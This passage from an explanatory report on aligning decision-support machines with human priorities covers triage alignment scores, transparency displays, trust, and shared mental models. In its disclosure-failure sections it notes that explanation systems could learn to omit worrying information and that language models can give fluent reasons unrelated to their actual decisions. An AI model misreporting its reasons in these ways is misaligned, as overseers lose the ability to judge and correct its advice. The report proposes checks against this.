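Adams and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions and answers from outside medicine, one labelled for moral values and the other for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring was right 68% of the time on the qualities, compared with 57% for prompting, and 59% of the time on the moral values, compared with 55%. When smaller models had to match all five qualities at once, only scoring did better than chance. Prompted models also did poorly on profiles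 that were low on every attribute, because their training favours answers that are high on them. Scoring did about equally well on high and low profiles.

Combining attributes can let an irrelevant one change the decision. Suppose the same medic has an affiliation focus of 0.9, but neither patient belongs to her unit, so affiliation should make no difference. If the model mistakenly scores the thief at 0.5 for affiliation and the other patient at 0.2, the distances become 0.64 and 0.76, and the system switches to the thief. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes how to remedy this by predicting how relevant each attribute is to the decision. Kitware is now extending its system to cyber defence, where the competing goals are keeping data confidential, accurate and available.

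### What an alignment score can hide

An alignment score measures how closely a machine's decisions match a person's. The simplest version is the share of test cases in which the machine picks the option that the person, or someone with the target attributes, would pick. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, hopes to use such a score to establish how much people should trust an algorithm.

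Two machines can have the same score but pose very different dangers. Suppose the searcher, with $w = 0.8$, compares two machines over 20 buildings. Machine A uses a weight of 0.75. Machine B uses the correct weight but treats very high readings as sensor faults and recommends walking in.

| Threat probability | Buildings | Searcher's choice | Machine A | Machine B | Cost of a mismatch, by her weights |
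|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | Walk in | Walk in | Walk in | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | Deploy | Walk in | Deploy | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | Deploy | Deploy | Walk in | 5.2 |

Each machine matches her choice at 15 of the 20 buildings, so both score 75%. She would lose 2 units in total by following Machine A's advice where it differs from her choice, and 26 by following Machine B's, which would also have her go unprotected into five buildings that almost certainly hold threats. A better score would add up these losses instead of counting matches.

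In *ALIGN*, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 32B had nearly the same average score across the six triage attributes, at 75.0% and 75.3%. But on risk aversion Mistral scored 56% and Qwen 88%, while on moral desert Mistral scored 83% and Qwen 67%. The average would mislead a user who cared mainly about risk. However, the gap on risk aversion comes from 5 answers out of 16, because the dataset has only eight scenarios on that attribute, each scored against a high and a low target.

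### What In the Moment found

A machine that ignores the target should score about 50% on this dataset, because its answer usually fits either the high target or the low one. In *ALIGN*, the unaligned models scored almost exactly that. Prompting raised the average to between 66% and 75%, depending on the model. Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, reached 81% in its smaller version and 83% in its larger one, but both versions scored only 50% on fairness.

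McVay and colleagues report more recent results for the programme's four later attributes. The aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline did on each attribute alone, on several artificial profiles that combined two attributes, and on profiles of all four taken from real participants. The advantage held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, and was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores.

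The result for real four-attribute profiles is the most useful because an actual medic has a position on all four attributes at once. Still, beating a baseline that doesn't use the target shows only that designers can steer these systems, not that the systems match a particular medic closely enough to stand in for her. *ALIGN* also acknowledges that its scores have no established link to clinical outcomes, so a system could match a medic perfectly and still treat patients badly.

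The programme also has not settled which attributes to match. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that no standard set exists and asks researchers to find attributes that predict trust in AI. That is a reasonable aim for a programme about delegation, but people may trust a machine because it shares a preference that should not influence triage.

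### Matching decisions, reasons or both

A machine can make the same decision as a person for a reason she would reject. In another scenario from the triage dataset, six casualties arrive at a field hospital where the medic has one inexperienced assistant. She can treat three patients herself, with a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance, or the two can treat all six together, with a moderate chance for each. The dataset labels splitting the patients as the choice of someone highly averse to risk.

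The label can be justified mathematically, though it looks odd. Suppose the high, moderate and low chances are 80%, 50% and 20%, and each patient's survival is independent of the others'. Three patients survive on average under either plan, but the number varies less if the medic splits them between high and low chances, with a standard deviation of 0.98 instead of 1.22.

When prompted for high risk aversion, Llama 2 chose to split the patients. But the reason in its response was that treating them together would probably lower overall survival, which concerns the average outcome rather than the variation. If treating everyone together saved slightly more people on average but with more variation, a machine that followed this reasoning would treat them together, even though a risk-averse medic might still split them.

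Park and colleagues tested which kind of match people want. They had 121 people complete a values questionnaire and compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Suppose a participant valued caring for others above achievement and chose the party. The adviser that matched both her decision and her reasons recommended the party because going would show that she cared. The adviser that matched only her decision recommended it because going would strengthen her reputation. The adviser that matched only her reasons recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

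Participants chose to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their reasons and the decision, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision. The last two figures are too close to suggest that people generally put matching reasons first. Participants seem instead to have liked hearing a case for the other option in terms they cared about. The design may have exaggerated this preference, because only one adviser argued for the other option, while participants who wanted support for the decision their values favoured were split between two advisers, which together received 60% of the choices.

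In new tasks, participants could refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message for review, and 38% of choices about letting one act. The choices about consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, including screening job candidates and responding to a hostile public comment, so different tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. When participants did let an adviser act, they chose all three about equally often.

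Participants whose questionnaires showed the clearest priorities gave an adviser the most to match, but they were also more reluctant to use one. The third of participants with the strongest preference for one value over its rival refused help with drafting 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest preference.

Several features of the study limit how well it applies to high-risk work. The choices were hypothetical, with no deadline and no lives at stake. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the option that counted as the opposite. In the new tasks, participants chose without seeing what each adviser would do. A searcher planning tomorrow's route might welcome an argument for the other option, but at the door she has little time to weigh one, and following it could get her hurt. The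 percentages may not apply to her work, but Park and colleagues' recommendation to assess decisions and reasons separately for each role probably does.

### A fixed profile or continuous adaptation

The designer can set the searcher's profile before the mission and keep it fixed, or let the machine revise it after every choice. Bhat and Shi's two experiments suggest that the better option depends on how good the starting profile is. The adaptive learner's large gain in agreement came from the 24-participant experiment, in which the program began by treating every weight as equally likely.

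In their other experiment, with 30 participants, the program began with an average profile from earlier participants in the same task. People then followed the advice of each of the three versions at 35 or 36 of the 40 buildings. The average profile left little for adaptation to correct, probably because the participants were all students at one university and had similar priorities. An average profile would fit a more varied group less well.

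Participants in that experiment also said they would rely less on the adaptive learner (3.70 on a seven-point scale) than on the non-learner (4.34). Bhat and Shi suggest that small adjustments may have made the program seem unpredictable. The difference in intended reliance was the only significant one among seven measures, so it could be chance, but the explanation is plausible. If the machine's estimate of $w$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during a mission, its threshold for recommending the robot falls from 0.43 to 0.25. With the same reading of 0.35 at both buildings, it could recommend walking in at the third and using the robot at the ninth. A searcher who didn't know the estimate had changed could easily mistake the different recommendations for a fault.

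Adaptation can also make an error worse, as when a machine mistakes a trusting searcher's compliance for agreement. Or the machine may adapt to a temporary state. If the searcher is exhausted by the end of the day and stops waiting for the robot, the machine will start recommending that she walk in, at the time she most needs a reminder of her usual standard.

A fixed profile avoids these errors, but any initial mistakes in it remain. It also doesn't reflect new orders, such as a commander's decision to bring the deadline forward.

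A sensible compromise is to start from a group average, adjust it using the searcher's interview and rehearsal, and revise it only between missions, with her approval. Such revisions are easier in systems that score options separately from choosing them. The language model's scores don't depend on the target profile, so designers can store them and apply a new profile with simple arithmetic, whereas a prompted model has to be rerun on every question. During a mission, a new order from the commander should take effect at the next door, but a run of unusual choices can usually wait until the debriefing.

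## Showing the person what the machine intends and why

Even after the designer sets the machine's weight on health to 0.8, the searcher sees only a recommendation at each door. She can't tell whether the machine is using her priorities, a group average or an estimate that drifted during the last mission. To judge the advice, she needs to know the machine's current goal, its next action, its reasons, the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

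### Three levels of disclosure

Researchers call this kind of disclosure transparency, and many of them organise it with a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a theory of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around her, what it means and what will probably happen next. They sorted what a machine should disclose into three matching levels. At a door where the drone reports a 35% chance of a threat, the messages could be:

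| Level | What it covers | Message to the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goal and proposed action | "Goal: search the street without injury and with little delay. Next: send the armoured robot through door 3." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints on its choice | "Threat reading is 35%. With a health weight of 0.8, the robot is worth its delay above 25%." |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | "Robot: 10 units of delay, no injury. Walking in: no delay, 35% chance of injury. True threat may be anywhere from 20% to 50%." |

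The level 2 message can reveal a difference in goals before it causes harm. At a door with a reading of 10%, a machine wrongly using a weight of 0.6 gives the same advice as one using 0.8. But if the message adds that the robot is worth its delay only above 67%, she can see that the machine would accept far more danger than she would, and correct it before they reach a door where the difference changes the advice.

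The level 3 message lets her apply her own weights to the predicted outcomes, whatever weights the machine used. She can also use it to judge whether more information would help. A range of 20% to 50% includes her threshold of 25%, so a second scan could change the decision. If the range were 30% to 50%, the robot would be the better choice at every value in it, and scanning again would waste time.

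Chen and colleagues don't think a person always needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. They also don't expect transparency to always raise trust. If the drone often misses threats, a good display should make the searcher trust the advice less. The aim is for her to accept good advice and reject bad advice, so an experiment that measures only trust can't show whether a display works.

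### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers of human-machine teams also ask for observability, predictability and directability, which apply to the whole working relationship as well as to individual messages.

Observability means that teammates can see the machine's status, knowledge and intentions. Machine B in the earlier comparison treated very high threat readings as sensor faults and recommended walking in. If its display had shown "reading of 90% ignored, sensor fault assumed", the searcher could have caught the error at the first dangerous door.

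A machine is predictable if its teammates can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Programs that learn by trial and error are hard to predict. Lyons and colleagues describe one that, while playing Pac-Man, ignored nearby pellets and moved closer to a hostile ghost. They also describe spacecraft in a cooperative game that learned to spin as they flew, which looked odd but didn't get in a human partner's way. Designers can therefore tolerate some strange behaviour if it doesn't disrupt anyone's plans. In the search task, a change in the machine's estimate of the searcher's weight would disrupt plans, so the machine should announce the new threshold before using it.

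Directability means teammates can influence what the machine does. Chen and colleagues include changing its assumptions. If the searcher knows the drone's camera is dirty, she should be able to tell the machine to discount the readings. That is much less work than overruling its advice at every door. The helicopter assistant's four buttons gave pilots both observability and directability by displaying the task the system had inferred and letting them correct it.

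### What happens when machines disclose more

Showing people what a machine intends and why usually seems to help. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. They found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. But the results varied with the task and the display, and the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) notes higher workload and slower decisions under some conditions.

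The average benefit can hide a serious weakness. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, each with a stated weight. The program was right 80% of the time, and participants knew it could be wrong.

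With low transparency, the display showed how the program weighted the three factors. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. When the program failed to account for something, such as rain on a vehicle's route, the symbol for it was missing from the graph, so a careful participant could have caught the mistake.

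In the first experiment, participants accepted correct advice 92% of the time with high transparency and 88% with low transparency. But high transparency didn't make them better at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the program whether it was right or wrong. In the second experiment, high transparency again helped participants accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. It also made their correct decisions faster.

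Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these results with those of four earlier experiments on similar tasks. On average, high transparency improved accuracy, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. Accuracy improved because people accepted more correct advice, but their bias towards agreeing with the advice also increased.

This result is mixed for the searcher. If the machine's advice is right at 80 of 100 doors, raising her acceptance of that correct advice from 88% to 92% gives her about three more good decisions. The display would not help her at the other 20 doors, and at one of them the machine may advise her to enter when there is a threat inside.

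Letting participants choose the level of transparency didn't improve their accuracy. They asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they had rated as difficult. Labelling a mission as high risk, with more of their bonus at stake, made no significant difference to how often they asked. The participants were novices and nobody could get hurt, so searchers might behave differently, but designers shouldn't assume that they will ask for reasons when the stakes are highest.

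Uncertainty is harder to communicate than reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which showing more of the program's reasoning improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but labelling its advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident didn't improve accuracy. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports two experiments based on the three-level model, in which trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding information about uncertainty didn't raise it further. That could be a good outcome, since learning that a prediction is uncertain is a poor reason to trust it more. A label such as "somewhat confident" may also be too vague to use. The searcher could make better use of a message that the scan is blurred and that a reading below 25% would change the recommendation.

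### Why the best teams don't share everything

Lyons and colleagues cite research on human teams in fast-moving tasks, which found that the best teams conveyed high-level intent well and didn't share all the information they had. This reduced overload and let them concentrate on important issues. There would also be little point in having separate members if they all knew everything.

Lyons and colleagues note that members of effective teams offer information before anyone asks for it, so their teammates need to ask fewer questions. In one drone simulation, teams with a computer teammate performed as well as novice human teams but volunteered less information. If a machine answered every question but never volunteered information, the searcher would have to guess what to ask.

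Research on commander's intent suggests that a short message should state priorities. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes an experiment that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements giving priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. The statements of priorities led to better shared interpretation and made people more adaptable.

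A likely reason is that priorities still apply after a plan fails. Suppose the machine tells the searcher, "Robot to door 4 next." If rubble blocks door 4, she can't tell where the robot will go. A barely longer message that gives the priority, "Saving the robot for buildings the drone can't see into", lets her work out that the robot will probably go to door 6, where the shutters are closed.

Short messages can be misunderstood, so a machine that sends them should use terms whose meanings the team has already agreed on. Holder notes that in Shattuck's experiment with army commanders, some commanders and their subordinates disagreed about what words such as "delay" meant, and having worked together for longer didn't significantly improve the match between a commander's intent and his subordinate's actions.

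### Trusting a machine that agrees

Explanations and agreement could each make a person trust a machine. Smith and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in a pilot study for DARPA's triage programme. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's crowdworking site.

Each participant made choices in four written triage scenarios and then reviewed a decision-maker's choices in four similar ones. In one pair, both scenarios included a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the injury, its cause and the child's sex were different. These differences made it harder for participants to notice that they were seeing the same kind of choice again. The decision-maker chose either the same way as the participant or the opposite way, and participants rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. One group could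 open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none.

Agreement with the decision-maker's choice raised participants' trust. In the baseline group, where participants could press a button to see an explanation, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If half of the participants would otherwise have given a rating of "agree" or above, that would raise the share to about 65%. The evidence that explanations affected trust was weaker. Participants who got no explanation had 0.64 times the baseline odds of a higher rating, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically instead of behind a button made almost no difference.

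Smith and colleagues' study doesn't establish when explanations help most. They conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when the participant and the decision-maker already agreed, and so reinforce trust more than they create it, but their statistical model doesn't support this. In the model, removing the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by an estimated 0.64 when the two disagreed and about 0.90 when they agreed. The estimated effect was therefore larger when they disagreed, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

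The effect of agreement is the better supported result, and it is partly encouraging. When a triage decision has no right answer, a medic can treat agreement as some evidence of whether the machine shares her priorities, which is sensible to consider before delegating to it.

But agreement is poor evidence that the machine is competent, particularly for someone who isn't competent herself. Suppose the searcher misreads a scan and wants to walk into a dangerous building. She will probably trust a machine that makes the same mistake more than one that recommends using the robot, even though the second machine's advice is what she needs. If Smith and colleagues are right, explanations would make this problem worse, because they would strengthen her confidence when she already agreed and do little when the machine had detected something she had missed. Disagreement lowered trust in this study,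 where participants had no way to learn whose choice had been better. People can welcome disagreement when the stakes are low, as they did with the everyday advisers that shared their reasons but not their decisions.

### Robots that propose, learn and explain

Disclosure can also help the machine learn, because a person can correct an inference only if she knows about it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that someone teaching a machine her goals has to keep track of its current estimate of them. This may be too hard without help, so the machine should report that estimate.

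*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested a two-way exchange of this kind with 135 people. Each participant commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map of 400 squares. The team also had to weigh four goals: saving time, investigating possible bombs, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers told the commander how much each goal counted, in percentages that added up to 100, but the scouts had to infer the percentages.

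In each round, every scout proposed a move and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts treated acceptance as a sign that the move fitted the commander's values. They also treated the commander's answers as an attempt to teach them, so they inferred what would make that set of answers more helpful than the alternatives. They then updated their estimate of those values and moved. Because the scouts could make only one set of proposals per round, the commander couldn't steer them by rejecting moves until the right one came up.

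The researchers divided participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason, for example, that the route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw this reason plus a fuller explanation of what the move would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values was changing.

The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. By the end, the scouts scored about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with short reasons and 0.5 with full explanations. Four goals form six pairs, so 0.5 corresponds to about four and a half pairs in the correct order and 0.2 to just over three and a half, compared with three from guessing. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so the explanations must have worked by improving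 the commanders' feedback.

The scores for short and full explanations didn't differ significantly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders may have had no attention to spare for the extra detail, or that the detail couldn't improve their feedback much because each round allowed only eight combinations of answers.

Full explanations did help commanders estimate the scouts' current values. From the halfway point onwards, commanders who received them were the most accurate. Those who saw only proposals didn't get better at this during the game, although they watched the scouts throughout. A searcher who sees only recommendations may likewise learn little about the machine's priorities, even after searching many rooms with it.

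Trust didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Yuan and colleagues note that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so commanders had little reason to distrust them. The researchers didn't test whether better alignment improved the team's performance. Because they assigned the commanders' values, the experiment shows that scouts can learn priorities the commanders were given in a briefing, which may be easier to teach consistently than a person's own half-formed preferences.

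Later work has moved closer to that harder case. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) drops the assumption that there is one true set of values for the robot to discover. It gives the person and the robot their own values and examines what happens when the robot does or doesn't adopt the person's. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* studies household robots that use language models. These robots learn preferences from feedback, including direct instructions, and must also work within physical constraints. A person can tell such a robot much more than "accept" or "reject", which removes one of the limits the scouts' commanders faced.

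*Navigating Team Cognition* proposes making the exchange visible to the whole team. Its "Goal Terrain" is a shared map of goals and sub-goals that shows progress on each and forecasts whether it is still achievable. Both people and machines could consult and change the map. In the search task, it might show that the team is likely to miss the noon deadline, which would explain a change in the machine's advice without the searcher having to ask. The Goal Terrain is a concept and has no test results yet.

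### How disclosure fails

Too much detail can be as bad as too little, because the searcher has only a few seconds at the door and a full calculation would take her attention away from the building. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, although a machine can offset some of this by working out the consequences for her. The machine could reasonably show the action, the likely outcome and the main uncertainty at the door, and keep the calculation for rehearsals and debriefings. It should show her exceptions immediately, such as a new threshold or a reading it is ignoring.

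An explanation can also persuade without informing. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were twice as likely to comply with a route planner's request when they could see the reason for it. That is an improvement only if the requests were good. The short reasons in the scout game had a similar weakness, because they mentioned a move's main benefit and left out its downside. Yuan and colleagues' system also chose its explanations partly by how satisfied the commander had been with earlier ones. This may keep explanations readable, but such a system could also learn to leave out information that worries people.

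Designers can make persuasion less likely by including the recommendation's main drawback and the fact that would reverse it in every message. For example, "Walk in: saves 10 units" only promotes the recommendation. Adding "20% chance of injury, use the robot if you see signs of entry" gives the searcher something to check. Designers should then test the display on cases where the advice is wrong, because a display that only makes people more likely to agree will seem to work well whenever the advice is right.

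The hardest failure to notice is a stated reason that didn't drive the decision. A planner can build its explanation from the weights and probabilities that determined its choice, but a language model can write a sensible, fluent explanation that is unrelated to what produced its recommendation. People's trust ratings won't reveal this. In Smith and colleagues' study, the decision-makers were hypothetical and the researchers had set their choices in advance, so participants were judging explanations that had no working algorithm behind them.

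A designer can check a stated reason by changing the facts in a simulation. Suppose the machine recommends the robot "because the threat reading is 35%". The designer lowers the reading to 5% and changes nothing else. If the machine still recommends the robot and still offers a plausible reason, the reading probably didn't determine the recommendation. The designer should also change something the explanation never mentions, such as the colour of the door. If the recommendation changes, the explanation has left out something that influenced it. Neither check proves that an explanation is complete, but both can catch a false one before the searcher relies on it.

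## Building and checking a shared understanding of the task

A machine can use the searcher's priorities and explain its advice truthfully, but still send her into danger because its scan is out of date. She and the machine also need compatible understandings of the street, the equipment and each other's jobs to act together safely.

### What a shared mental model contains

A mental model is the knowledge someone uses to explain what is happening and predict what will happen next. A shared mental model is the overlap in team members' understanding of the task, the equipment and each other.

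| Part | What the searcher and machine might both need to know | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Nobody enters a building the drone can't see into | The machine recommends walking into a shuttered building |
| Equipment | The drone's readings go out of date within minutes | The searcher relies on a reading from an hour ago |
| Team | She watches for people entering buildings, and the machine tracks the robot's battery | Each assumes that the other is watching |

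In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) lists interaction as a fourth part, which covers who is responsible for what and when someone should step in.

This knowledge lets team members coordinate without talking. If the searcher stops outside a shuttered building, the machine can start moving the armoured robot towards her before she asks. In *Human-AI teams*, Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that sees how far a person has got in an experiment and prepares the materials for the next step. Silent coordination is most valuable when the workload is high and talking would take too long.

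The members' models don't have to match completely. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that teams benefit from different expertise, as long as members know who knows what. The searcher needs to know that the drone can't see through shutters, but not how software turns the drone's images into a threat level.

Team members' mental models can be similar without being accurate. *Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) cites research in which human teams with similar mental models performed better than teams with more accurate but less similar ones. Similarity helps people coordinate their actions, but it doesn't help them notice when they all make the same mistake.

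### What it means for a machine to hold one

Lindley and colleagues use "understanding" in machines to mean the representations a machine maintains and the actions it produces, without implying humanlike comprehension.

Nikolaidis and Shah made this precise for a robot with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choices. It lists the possible states of the work, the robot's actions and the reward for each action in each state. It also gives the probability $T(s, a, s')$ that the work moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the robot takes action $a$. In their version, only the person's next move is uncertain, so these probabilities represent what the robot expects the person to do. A policy, which assigns an action to every state, represents the robot's own role. In the search task, $T$ might include a 90% chance that the searcher moves on to door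 5 while the robot is busy at door 4.

A language model has no such table by default. It works from text, such as the mission order and a log of events, which can go out of date. A log may still list door 7 as clear after someone has gone in. Lindley and colleagues cite a study in which giving agents files of background context raised running costs and didn't generally improve their success. Having the right fact on file is therefore weak evidence that a machine understands it, and it is better to check whether the machine's plan changes when the fact does.

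### The same goal, different pictures

Suppose the searcher and the machine both give health a weight of 0.8, so both would use the robot when the probability of a threat is above 0.25. At 10:00 the drone estimates that probability at 0.1 for door 7. At 10:20 the searcher sees a man slip inside and puts the probability at 0.5. She waits at door 7 for the robot, but the machine is still using the drone's estimate and sends the robot to door 9. Their goals are aligned, but they act on different estimates because only she saw the man.

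Telling the machine about the man corrects the plan for door 7 without changing the rest. Raising its weight on health until it sent the robot to door 7 would be wrong, because it would then also use the robot at every other building with a reading of 0.1.

The US air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may be a far graver example, but its causes are disputed. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, states that Pentagon investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. According to these reports, the US had identified the site as military years earlier, although satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

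Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven, a battlefield intelligence system made by Palantir, to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

An investigation into the strike on a school in Iran began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. US lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted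 Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as unresolved and reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

If the press accounts are right, people who agreed on the aim of hitting a military site were wrong about what was there. Some of them were also wrong about their software, which they expected to check something its maker says it was not meant to check. Agreeing on the aim could not have corrected either mistake.

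### Briefing, read-back and rehearsal

A briefing gives the team a shared understanding of the task at the start. Hagemann and colleagues say it should cover the mission analysis, goals and strategy, and is most important in new situations with no standard procedure. The searcher's briefing should also give the time and source of each important fact and say who will watch for changes. For example, the machine can judge how far to rely on a drone's reading if the briefing includes "The drone detected nobody at door 7 at 10:00, and the searcher will report anyone who enters."

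During the mission, the team has to keep its shared understanding of the task up to date. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) draws on Clark and Brennan's theory of conversation, in which one person presents information and the other shows that they have understood it, by acknowledging it or responding sensibly. They continue until they understand each other well enough for their purpose, and they try to keep their combined effort low. A rough message followed by a quick question can take less work than a perfect message.

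Read-back, also called closed-loop communication, makes this check explicit. The searcher states a fact, the machine repeats it, and she confirms it is correct. But a program can repeat a fact without using it in its plan, so a more useful read-back includes the consequence: "Man entered door 7 at 10:20. Threat now 50%. Robot going to door 7 instead of door 9." The searcher can then check both the fact and its effect on the plan.

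Hagemann and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet studied the effects of closed-loop communication in human-AI teams. They thought people might find it disruptive and that it might suit only important or sensitive tasks. The searcher and machine could use it only for facts that would change the choice at a door.

Rehearsal can uncover misunderstandings that a briefing misses. The trainer could run a simulated mission, introduce a scan that contradicts an earlier one, and pause the simulation. The searcher and the machine would each describe the situation and predict what the other will do next. If the searcher expects the robot to wait for her and the machine plans to send it ahead, they can resolve the difference before anyone is in danger.

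### Switching roles with a robot

Human teams also use cross-training, in which members learn about each other's jobs, often by swapping them. Nikolaidis and Shah tested role swapping with a robot and 36 people recruited at MIT. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some participants wanted to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one before they placed the next. The researchers asked each person which they preferred, then started the robot with a clearly different plan.

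Participants trained in a virtual environment. In the cross-training group, the person and the robot took turns placing screws and drilling. When the person placed the screws, the robot updated its predictions of her actions. When she drilled, the robot raised the reward for the drilling actions she chose. In the comparison group, the person always placed the screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad.

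After training, participants chose what the robot should do at each stage. These choices matched the robot's policy 96% of the time in the cross-training group and 75% in the comparison group. The researchers also measured the robot's uncertainty about the person's next move, using the entropy rate:

$$H = -\sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s') \log T(s, \pi(s), s')$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the person wants the robot to take in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the work spends in that state. With logarithms to base 2, a state with two equally likely next moves has an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot learns that one move has a 90% chance, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Uncertainty fell further with cross-training among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout.

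Everyone then did the task with a real robot. Nikolaidis and Shah compared how smoothly the teams worked, but only for the 20 participants who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one.

| Average time | Cross-training | Rating the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

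Cross-trained pairs moved at the same time for 71% longer. The paper also reports a 41% decrease in the person's waiting time, but these averages give a decrease of 29%. (The comparison group waited 41% longer than the cross-trained group, which is probably where the figure comes from.)

Cross-trained participants also trusted the robot more to do the right thing at the right time, rating this 3.84 out of 5 compared with 2.82. But the groups didn't differ significantly when asked whether they and the robot were working towards agreed goals. The benefit seems to have come from knowing what their partner would do and when, which a common goal doesn't provide.

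It is less clear that swapping roles caused the benefit. Shah told MIT News she credited the person's adapting to the robot, which one-way ratings don't encourage. But swapping roles also let the robot watch people demonstrate how they wanted the drilling done. A fairer test would compare cross-training with demonstrations alone. The researchers also couldn't measure training time reliably, and the task was far simpler than searching a town.

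A designer could still adapt the idea with little effort by using a simulator in which the searcher plays the adviser and the program controls a simulated searcher. The program would learn from her recommendations how she wants to receive advice, and she would learn from the simulated searcher's choices what the program expects of her.

*Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, a journal follow-up, discusses using the measure of uncertainty after training, to detect human errors during the task. A sudden rise in uncertainty could mean that the person has made a mistake or changed her mind, so the robot should ask before correcting her.

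Lindley and colleagues study longer projects, in which people and AI agents often work at different times. They describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, and has to rebuild it when members' understandings diverge. In the search task, the team might need to rebuild it after a new deadline, the loss of the drone or a change of searcher. The new searcher could read every entry in the log and still not know which ones matter now. The researchers based this framework on two studies of teams and their own experience with agents, and have not yet tested it.

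### Comparing predictions and concepts

The most direct way to measure shared understanding is to have each team member predict what the other will do. The searcher could predict the machine's recommendation at 20 simulated doors, while the machine predicts her choices. The doors should have mid-range readings, old scans or conflicting evidence, since it is hard to infer either one's threshold from choices at readings near 0.1 or 0.9.

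The researcher should also compare both members' beliefs with what is in each building. A searcher and machine that rely on the same outdated map could predict each other perfectly and both be wrong about the buildings.

Concept ratings measure how people organise their knowledge. Two team members each rate how closely pairs of ideas, such as "closed shutters" and "danger", are related, and the researcher correlates their ratings. This works best for people, because a language model can fill in the same form but its ratings may have little to do with how it acts. Predictions are therefore a better test for a machine.

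### A puzzle that tests common ground

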